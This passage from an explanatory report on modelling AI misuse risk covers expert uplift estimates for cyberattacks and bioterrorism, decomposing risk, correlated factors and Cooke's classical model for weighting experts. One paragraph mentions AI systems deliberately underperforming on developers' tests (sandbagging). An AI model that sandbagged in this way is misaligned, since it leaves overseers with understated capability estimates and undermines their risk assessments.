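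### Nine cyber models and nine experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from amateur fraud to state espionage. Four security experts helped choose the scenarios, and one expert checked each baseline.

The organisers asked 43 security experts to estimate uplift, and nine agreed. They covered only one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small companies, in which criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it private. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a low value, a high value, a level of confidence and written reasons. They did this twice, with a discussion in between, so this one scenario required 900 sets of answers across the panel. AI systems acting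 as security experts supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight models.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected annual damage. An AI system able to solve every task in the benchmarks increased it further. AI raised the number of attacks in some scenarios and their chance of success in others, so no single factor explained the increases.

In the other two models, expected damage fell when attackers gained access to AI. The simulated experts sometimes argued that current AI tools would hinder a skilled group. But Murray and colleagues also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they saw little change in the risk. Comparing two totals for expected damage is safe only if the ranges behind them come from the same process.

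The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Part of the reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, aren't capped at 100 per cent. The difference still matters for planning such an exercise, because decomposition is usually pictured as specialists debating the chance of each step, which may overlook the quantities on which they differ most.

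There were also signs that 50 estimates may be too many. One expert apparently ignored the baseline they had just been shown and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This shows that experts use ranges in very different ways, but it doesn't test their accuracy, since an expert can have good reasons to be confident in an estimate far from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures directly for decisions.

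### What biologists expected from AI

Another approach is to ask specialists about the final harm under stated conditions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI system behind chatbots. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo of the same title, 27 of the 46 experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one field or the other.

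Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen possible AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had found each one, and for several safeguards. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

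| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of customers and orders by DNA suppliers | 0.4 per cent |

The generalists' forecasts were similar. The experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

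This is a good argument for dividing the question. The study's experts knew about laboratories and epidemics, but forecasting AI test scores takes different knowledge. Because the organisers had asked for the conditional risk separately, the rest of the answers were still useful despite the mistake about timing. If they had asked only for the overall risk, they would have had a figure of 0.3 per cent and no way to tell how much of it depended on a wrong forecast about AI.

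### Joining a biologist's answer to an AI forecast

The law of total probability shows how to replace the weak part. If E is the epidemic and C is the AI capability, then

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose a biologist holds the median views, 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given the capability. To be consistent, they can give the capability at most a 20 per cent chance, because 0.2 × 1.5 per cent already equals the overall 0.3 per cent. If they give it 5 per cent, their risk without the capability must be (0.3 − 0.05 × 1.5) / 0.95, or about 0.24 per cent. If a machine-learning specialist then puts the chance of the capability at 90 per cent, the combined risk is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.24, or about 1.4 per cent. This is nearly five times the biologist's own figure, though the biologist's estimates of the risk with and without the capability have not changed.

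But a group's medians may not fit together in this way, even if every member's answers do. In the invented panel below, all three experts think the epidemic is impossible without the capability.

| Expert | Chance of the capability | Risk given the capability | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Second | 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
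| Third | 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Median | 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 0.5 per cent, but the median overall risk is 0.2 per cent, because the three medians come from three different people. Using the mean of each column does not fix this, since 0.47 × 1.03 gives 0.48 per cent and the mean overall risk is 0.35 per cent. This is another reason to run the calculation for each expert first and combine only the results. The analyst can add an outside forecast of AI progress by substituting it into each biologist's answers separately.

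Another problem is that "AI matches the best team" covers both systems that barely match the team and systems that are far better than it. A biologist may have pictured the first kind, while the machine-learning specialist expects the second.

There is some evidence that people do not update as their conditional answers imply. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had passed the virologists' score. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader event that also included $1 trillion in damage. This was a different panel, and some members may not have heard about the test result. But anyone who replaced 0.3 with 1.5 per cent in April 2025 would have ended up far from a similar group's median months later.

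Asking about several levels of ability is better than asking about one threshold. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI. When the trial was run in mid-2025, 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI completed the three main tasks. The median forecast had been 27 per cent. After seeing this result, the forecasters estimated the risk of an outbreak if later trials found different success rates. The median estimates were 0.3 per cent for a success rate of 5 per cent, 0.7 per cent for 25 per cent and 1.3 per cent for 50 per cent. If a specialist in AI gave those three success rates chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the combined risk would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.3, or about 0.5 per cent. This calculation again uses medians, so a careful analyst would repeat it with each forecaster's own estimates. It shows how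 two specialists can contribute to one figure without learning each other's fields.

### When one step affects another

Decomposition is most likely to go wrong when analysts treat linked factors as independent. Any two factors may be linked, and the number of pairs rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is better at one part of an attack is probably better at the others too.

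The error can be very large in a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a tenth of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 20 per cent. The average success rate at each step is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27 per cent. An analyst who assumes that the steps are independent gets 0.27⁵, or 0.14 per cent. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or 5.9 per cent, about forty times higher. Nearly all the attackers who complete the first few steps are skilled, so the later steps rarely stop them.

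In principle, this can be solved by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at all the earlier ones. Those chances are 27, 43, 68, 84 and 88 per cent, and their product is 5.9 per cent. But the expert at the fifth step must picture someone who has already succeeded four times. In the SaferAI cyber models, Murray and colleagues asked experts to condition each step on the one before it. That works if experts take success at the previous step to mean success at every earlier step. An expert who allowed for only one earlier success would say 43 per cent at each of the last four steps, and the total would be about 1 per cent. When different specialists answer for different steps, each needs a written description of someone who has succeeded at all the earlier ones.

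Links between the number of attempts and their chance of success also matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful to attackers, leading to 100 attempts a year with a 10 per cent success rate, or not very useful, leading to 10 attempts a year with a 1 per cent success rate. The expected number of successes is the average of 10 and 0.1, or about 5 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 55, by the average success rate, 5.5 per cent, gives only about 3. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this link, although more people would presumably make an attempt if success became more likely.

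The best remedy is to put the common cause into the model. In the five-step example, the analyst would add the attacker's skill as a separate item and ask for success rates for skilled and unskilled attackers. If nobody can name the cause, it can help to use a copula, a function that makes quantities rise and fall together without changing the estimate for each one. But someone has to decide how strongly they move together, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this extra uncertainty can cancel out the benefit. They see this as a reason to use fewer factors.

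Some common causes affect every scenario. For example, developers' tests may understate an AI system's ability, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Every estimate that depends on those tests would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor if their models included it. A panel of biologists and security specialists would probably miss it, since each would take the test results as given.

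### Adding up across domains

A government may want to know the chance of an AI catastrophe from any source. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely 24 types of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24, if organisations and governments take no new measures.

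The chance that at least one of the 18 risks happens can't be calculated from the 18 figures alone, because it also depends on how the risks are correlated. If each risk had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. When the risks are unequal, the combined chance is at least as high as the largest of them, which in this survey was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It can't be higher than the sum of the risks, but here that sum is more than 100 per cent, so it doesn't narrow the range. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

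A common cause can bring the chance of at least one catastrophe far below 85 per cent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI develops in a way that makes it very hard to control. In that case, each of the 18 catastrophes has a 46 per cent chance of happening, and otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. The overall chance of each is still 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10 per cent. But the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent, because the catastrophes mostly happen together.

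Correlation doesn't lower the expected number of catastrophes, which is 18 × 0.1, or 1.8, in both cases, because expected values add up whether or not the events are linked. In the correlated case, there will most likely be no catastrophe, but if there is at least one, the expected number is about eight. A government that plans for one emergency at a time would be well prepared for the independent case but badly prepared for the correlated one.

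The 18 figures also count some events more than once. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", which the experts put at 21.5 and 21 per cent. Another category, competition between developers, is partly a cause of the others. If a company rushes out an unsafe system and a disaster follows, an expert on competition and an expert on weapons may both count that disaster. The participants estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so no single expert could remove the overlap.

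Double counting can also affect more detailed models. One of SaferAI's nine cyber models covers criminals who sell access to company networks, and it includes losses from later ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding its total to the totals from the ransomware models could count some losses twice. To avoid this, an analyst can define categories by the first harmful event, or assign each event to a single category before anyone starts estimating.

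Interactions have the opposite effect. Suppose an epidemic alone would kill 100,000 people, and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 1,000. During the epidemic, the same attack might kill 50,000, because the hospitals would be full. Adding the two separate estimates would miss 49,000 of those deaths. As with AI systems that operate biological software, the organiser has to ask about the combination explicitly.

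### Is the total a lower bound?

Any analyst's list of scenarios will be incomplete. Murray and colleagues concede that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, and that they gave up breadth so that experts could estimate each scenario in detail. Models of this kind can include a leak term, the chance that the harm occurs by a route the model leaves out. If the modelled routes give 2 per cent and the leak is 1 per cent, the total is about 3 per cent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity.

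Their method also leaves out some of the worst outcomes within each scenario. The experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty about the average damage from an attack, and a few extreme attacks may account for much of that average. The authors think they probably underestimate the total as a result where damage has a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are rare but still likely enough to matter.

This is why some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop regarded such totals as lower bounds. Leaving out scenarios does lower the total, but the total is a lower bound only if the estimates it includes are not too high, and there is reason to think some are. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected novices with AI to succeed about five times as often as they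 did. A model with several factors inflated that much could overstate the risk even if it left out half of the scenarios.

An analyst should therefore call a total a lower bound only after checking that none of the included factors is biased upward. If the total passes that check and is above a legal threshold, there is good reason to act. A total below the threshold is much less informative, since the missing scenarios could make up the difference. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that an incomplete total can help to compare safeguards, but that assuring the public that a system is safe requires an upper bound or a worst case. The organiser can at least ask each specialist how much of the risk in their field the listed scenarios cover, and publish the answers beside the total.

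### How much detail is worth having?

Several workshop participants doubted that current data could support very detailed models. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that extra detail may give a false sense of accuracy and make the result depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Murray and colleagues accept part of this concern. An expert estimating a broad step can draw on a general sense of how often it succeeds, including by routes nobody has listed. If the analyst splits the step, the estimate may miss those routes, and each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out the smaller steps. The combined estimate may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

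A rough calculation shows when splitting the risk into factors is worthwhile. Suppose an expert who estimates the whole risk directly is usually right to within a factor of ten. If the analyst splits the risk into ten factors, each right to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is usually right to within a factor of 2^√10, or about nine, which is hardly better than the direct estimate. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product can be wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. With four factors, the corresponding figures are four and sixteen. Splitting the risk into a few factors can therefore beat a direct estimate, but splitting it into many might do so only if the experts know each factor very well and do not share a bias.

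*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives an example of a short chain. Its model has six factors, including the number of people with a relevant background, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. Righetti estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent if AI could teach specialised skills and help with planning, and nobody took countermeasures. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the 1 per cent estimate is wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

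These figures also seem to fit the 0.3 and 1.5 per cent that the 46 biology experts gave for all epidemics caused by people, as the risk from small groups should be lower than the risk from everyone. Because Righetti is an author of both studies and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with the surveys for both, this agreement supports the arithmetic more than it supports the estimates of the risk itself.

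The strongest case for decomposition is that people can question and update each factor separately, which is useful even if the total is no more accurate. A reader who disagrees with Righetti's estimate can change one factor and see what happens to the total, rather than only being able to say that the overall figure seems too high or too low. When a new trial appears, the analyst can update only the factor it bears on. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may disagree about the total damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is often all that a decision requires.

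No study has yet shown that splitting an AI risk into parts gives more accurate totals than asking about it directly, and such a study would be hard to design for catastrophes. Organisers can use both methods with little extra work. They can ask each specialist for the overall risk before showing them the model, then compare those answers with the calculated total. If the two are far apart, the specialists may have thought of routes that the model leaves out, or they may have seen steps in the model that they had overlooked. Organisers can ask them which, and correct the model or the estimates before publishing either figure.

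## Should experts with better test scores count for more?

Experts vary greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. If an analyst tests them and gives more weight to those who score best, the combined ranges are usually narrower than with equal weights and almost as well calibrated. But most of the evidence comes from panels on a single subject. A biologist's score is not comparable with a security specialist's, so for AI risk it makes sense to test and weight experts within each field.

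### How the classical model works

The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. He named it for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it in nuclear safety, in public health and during the long eruption on Montserrat.

Each expert answers the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and usually about ten seed questions. The seed questions have to come from the expert's own field. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, cite evidence that scores on general-knowledge questions do not predict how well experts do in their own subject.

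For every question, the expert gives a 5/50/95 per cent range. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst works out what share of the N seed answers fell into each interval, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures the gap between s and p by their relative entropy:

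I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. For a well-calibrated expert and independent seeds, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would show a gap at least as large as the one observed:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

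The score is therefore a p-value, and higher is better. Three patterns of answers on ten seeds show how it behaves:

| Seed answers in the four intervals | Truth inside the 90 per cent range | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The ideal counts would be 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get with ten seeds.

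The model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, if known, and typically widens it by 10 per cent at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than a uniform spread over this interval. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the interval that the expert's three values mark off, the score is

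Inf = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Suppose the widened interval runs from 0 to 120. An expert who answers 30, 60 and 90 scores 0.37. An expert who answers 45, 60 and 75, a range half as wide, scores 0.95. The analyst can use a logarithmic scale for quantities that could differ by orders of magnitude, such as the number of attacks.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

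w = C × Inf if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1, and uses them to average the experts' whole probability distributions. This is a linear pool with unequal weights. Suppose the expert who scored 0.83 for calibration has an average information score of 0.37, and the one who scored 0.002 has 0.95. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives about 0.31 and 0.002, so the well-calibrated expert gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration because, according to Cooke's *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

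The cut-off encourages honesty because, with it, experts get their highest expected weight in the long run by stating what they believe. The theory does not determine its value. Analysts often choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seeds, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can also use a conventional threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight.

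With global weights, the analyst averages each expert's information score over all the seeds, so each expert has the same weight on every question. With item weights, the analyst uses the expert's information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic has less influence there. Item weights help only if experts know which topics they are unsure about. Cooke says that, anecdotally, item weights do better as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

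### What the published studies show

Many experts do badly on the seed questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes and airport safety to invasive fish. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Most studies had at least one expert who scored above that level, but an organiser could not have identified them by job title, since all had been recruited as experts.

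The analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they test the weights on the seed questions. They set the weights on some seeds and test them on the rest. With ten seeds, they set the weights on eight, score the combined forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing eight. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies when forecasts were scored by calibration multiplied by informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a chance of less than one in five million.

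The advantage came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43 against 0.54), but both scores are good, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. In 33 of these studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score when at least half of the seeds were used to set the weights. As a rule of thumb, that means ranges about half as wide. For most planning this is a good trade, but someone who mainly fears an unlikely disaster might prefer the wider range.

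The published figures on middle estimates give only modest support for weighting experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. The usual way, averaging the experts' medians, did worst. Its typical error was 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted pool of distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted pool. These ratios imply that equal weighting had an error only about 1.13 times that of performance weighting. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which any panel can do without seed questions. The 13 per cent difference may also overstate the benefit of weighting, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and measure the errors.

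One question from that data set shows why it is better to pool distributions than to average medians. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. Averaging the ends of the ranges is also a mistake. If one expert gives a 90 per cent range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

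### Are high scorers just lucky?

With ten seeds, an expert could score well by luck, a concern that Robert Winkler and colleagues, among others, have raised. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers 1,000 times per study. For every seed, they randomly assigned the experts' ranges to imaginary experts, so that each one had a mixture of real people's answers. They then scored every shuffled panel.

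If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. Shuffling spreads bad answers across everyone, so if some people are consistently better, the real panel should contain more high scores and have a higher average. The real average was above 95 per cent of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and Cooke's 2022 update, with 58 studies and 615 experts, gives a fifth to a quarter.

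This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty about seeds. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the assumption behind equal weighting, but this doesn't follow, because experts may differ in lasting ways even if ten seeds are too few to show who is better. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* (Winkler and Clemen, 1992) makes a similar point about forecasting in general. Weighted averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, and an important reason is that the estimated weights are unstable. The result in 42 of 49 studies is better evidence for weighting, because it tests the weights themselves.

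### The case against weighting

Ten seed questions are not many. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time. This expert has a 24 per cent chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on five seeds, and a 14 per cent chance on ten. If the ranges contain the truth 80 per cent of the time, even 50 seeds aren't enough to tell the two experts apart reliably.

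Cooke replies that the model only needs to detect large differences between experts, and that these are common. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten seeds are enough to identify the worst experts in a panel like that. They are much less useful for choosing between two good experts, although the formula can still give one three times the weight of the other.

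The weights can also change a lot when a single seed is removed. In one panel of the joint European and US nuclear study, eight experts answered 23 seeds. Cooke found that one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which seed was left out, and another's from 0 to 0.59. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different groups of 13 seeds, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it. The combined forecast can vary less than the weights do if several experts are good, because it then matters little which of them gets the most weight. But Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

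Performance weighting often gives one expert all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. Clients find this hard to accept, and Cooke and Goossens suggest telling them that experts with zero weight are still valuable. Those experts' reasons stay on record, and their answers show how much the result would change if the leading expert had not taken part. Some evidence also supports relying on one expert. In the 49 later studies, performance weighting had a larger advantage when it used the best expert alone than when it spread the weight. This is reassuring when panel members have similar knowledge, but much less so when they know different things.

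A more basic objection is that experts are scored on seed questions rather than the questions people want answered. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model on questions not used to set the weights, by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights on the rest and predicting the missing answer. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

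Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting, and gave an example. Two experts put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80 and 20 per cent, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined chance of heads is 50 per cent. If we remove one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the 80 per cent view as under the other. The combined chance of heads rises to 68 per cent, leaving only 32 per cent for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect. Each time, the test shifts weight towards the expert who thought the missing answer less likely. Tests that leave out a fifth of the seeds probably have some of this bias too, but performance weighting still did better in most of them.

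No way of splitting the seeds can show that good scores carry over to the targets. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. The target answers do occasionally become available, as in a Dutch study of property investment. Five experts estimated 16 published rent indices as seeds, and the actual rents of 15 of the firm's properties as targets. Score-based weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. Cooke and Goossens report a calibration score of 0.33 for this forecast on the seeds, against 0.06 for equal weighting. With the 15 rents included a year later, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. The manager's forecast thus remained well calibrated, but on the seeds the medians from equal weighting had been slightly closer to the truth. This is also only one study, and its targets were very similar to its seeds.

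Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. More broadly, they object that expertise in a subject is hard to measure reliably enough to weight people by it. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply, points out that their evaluation left out the large public record of expert performance. Both sides have a point, because the record shows that weighting improves scores on seed questions, whose answers are already known, but the people who collected it also designed the method and chose how to score it.

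The choice of score affects which experts count for more. Cooke rejects the Brier score and similar scores for weighting experts, using the example of two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is badly calibrated, but it rains on every day they give more than a 50 per cent chance and on none of the others. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score. Cooke regards this as a defect, because anyone who took the second forecaster's percentages literally would be misled. But that forecaster correctly separated the rainy days from the dry ones, and most people would rather have their advice. Cooke's classical model mainly rewards experts for stating their uncertainty accurately, and gives much less credit for knowing more.

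### Weights for experts from different fields

Using one calibration score across all fields is a serious problem for a panel of specialists. Suppose a virologist and a network-security specialist answer the same twenty seed questions, half from each field. The virologist knows little about networks, admits it by giving wide ranges, and has an overall calibration score of 0.8. The security specialist is excellent on networks but overconfident about viruses, and scores 0.1. On a target question about networks, the virologist's information score is 0.5 and the security specialist's is 1.5. Even with item weights, the virologist's product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the security specialist's is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so the virologist gets 73 per cent of the weight. An optimised cut-off might entirely exclude the security specialist, the only person who understands the topic.

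Giving the security specialist zero weight would lose knowledge that nobody else on this panel has. The usual defence of zero weights, which Cooke and Goossens give, is that the other experts have already contributed what the unweighted expert knows. That may be true of ten volcanologists who have read the same papers, but it is not true of this panel.

Giving each specialist seed questions from their own field does not make the scores comparable either. Cooke and Goossens warn that information scores cannot be compared across studies, because each depends on the other experts' answers and the interval the analyst built from them. Calibration scores can in principle be compared if the number of seed questions is the same. But if one expert scores 0.7 on routine laboratory work and another scores 0.3 on the behaviour of criminal groups, the gap may only mean that criminal groups were harder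 to predict that year.

It is better to have a separate panel for each part of the question. In a study of gas pipelines, the analysts retrospectively split both the panel and the seeds into an environmental part and a corrosion part. For AI risk, there could be one panel, with its own seeds and weights, for each main factor in the risk model (attempts, chance of success and harm). The analyst would then multiply the panels' answers instead of averaging them, and so would not have to decide whether a virologist's 0.7 is better than a security specialist's 0.3.

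Separate panels have drawbacks. Three panels need about thirty seed questions, and each panel needs several members, although people with the right knowledge are scarce. The only member of a panel always gets a weight of 1, so the analyst can use the seed questions only to judge whether to trust that person's ranges. The analyst also has to specify how the factors are linked. Some questions, such as the overall chance of a catastrophe, fall outside any single panel's expertise. On these questions, a test score is not a sound basis for giving a biologist more weight than a machine-learning researcher, so the analyst should weight the experts equally or report their answers separately.

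Within each panel, a fixed cut-off of 0.01 or 0.05 seems safer than an optimised one. It excludes experts whose ranges are clearly unreliable, but does not give all the weight to whoever happened to do best on ten seeds. The organiser should still read an excluded expert's reasons, in case the others missed something. The equally weighted result is also worth publishing. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using it if its calibration is acceptable. If the two results are close, there is no need to argue about weights.

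Weighting also can't correct a panel in which everyone is wrong. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, Cooke and Goossens report that all four experts scored badly, and so did every combination of their judgments. This could easily happen with AI. Most of the biology experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists, and no set of weights would have made much difference.

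### What could serve as seeds for AI risk?

A good seed tests the same knowledge as the target. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch flood defences whose targets were errors in predicted water levels at more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. For seeds, the analysts used the same errors at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. A study of space debris used less suitable seeds, the numbers of tracked fragments that entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers went up and down almost at random, so the scores were little help in identifying who understood debris.

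By analogy, seeds for AI risk should be milder or smaller versions of the events in the risk model. An organiser would probably have to write them from scratch. Some possibilities are:

| Panel | Possible seed | Related target |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task in a trial with unpublished results | Chance that an attempt with AI help succeeds |
| Computer security | Number of ransomware attacks that companies report next month | Number of attempts in a year |
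| Machine learning | Score of a forthcoming AI model on a private test | When AI will reach a dangerous level of ability |
| Governance | Share of DNA suppliers that fill a test order without checking the customer | Chance that a safeguard fails |

Unpublished results are especially useful because the analyst can score the experts immediately and nobody can look up the answers. Cooke and colleagues note that wording a target question precisely often brings to mind measurements that somebody has made but not published. AI developers and government testers probably have many such results. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices would have made an excellent seed question before publication, since the median forecast was far too high, but it is useless now because anyone in the field may know the answer.

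Seed questions on AI also go out of date. A high score on questions about last year's models shows that an expert understood those models, but the next generation may behave differently. Volcanologists have less of this problem because volcanoes change little between panels. An organiser could add a few new seeds every few months and drop the oldest, but scores from a shorter record depend more on luck. There is no good way around this, which is a reason to use AI seeds to find badly overconfident experts rather than to make fine distinctions between good ones.

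The seeds must also be reasonably independent. Suppose an organiser uses one new model's scores on ten different tests, and the model turns out to be better than expected. An expert's 90 per cent ranges might contain all ten results, but every result is above the expert's median estimate. This gives counts of 0, 0, 10 and 0 and a calibration score of about 0.001, which is worse than the score of the expert whose ranges missed six times out of ten. But this expert made only one mistake, underestimating one model. Ten seeds from different models, developers and types of task would be a much fairer test.

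Seed questions can test how well experts estimate quantities, such as attempts per year or the share of novices who succeed, but they can't show whose probability for a rare catastrophe is closest to the truth. Fortunately, the experts in SaferAI's ransomware study disagreed most about quantities. But the study already asked each expert for 50 estimates, and ten seed questions would add a fifth to that. Cooke and Goossens find that experts tire after two hours, so an organiser who wants to include seed questions may have to ask fewer target questions.

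Some questions may have no suitable seeds. Nobody can name a measurement that tests whether an expert is good at judging how AI systems far more capable than today's would behave. In such cases, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to give up on performance weighting and aim for something more modest, such as an accurate survey of what the experts think.

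## Does letting experts see each other's reasons improve the result?

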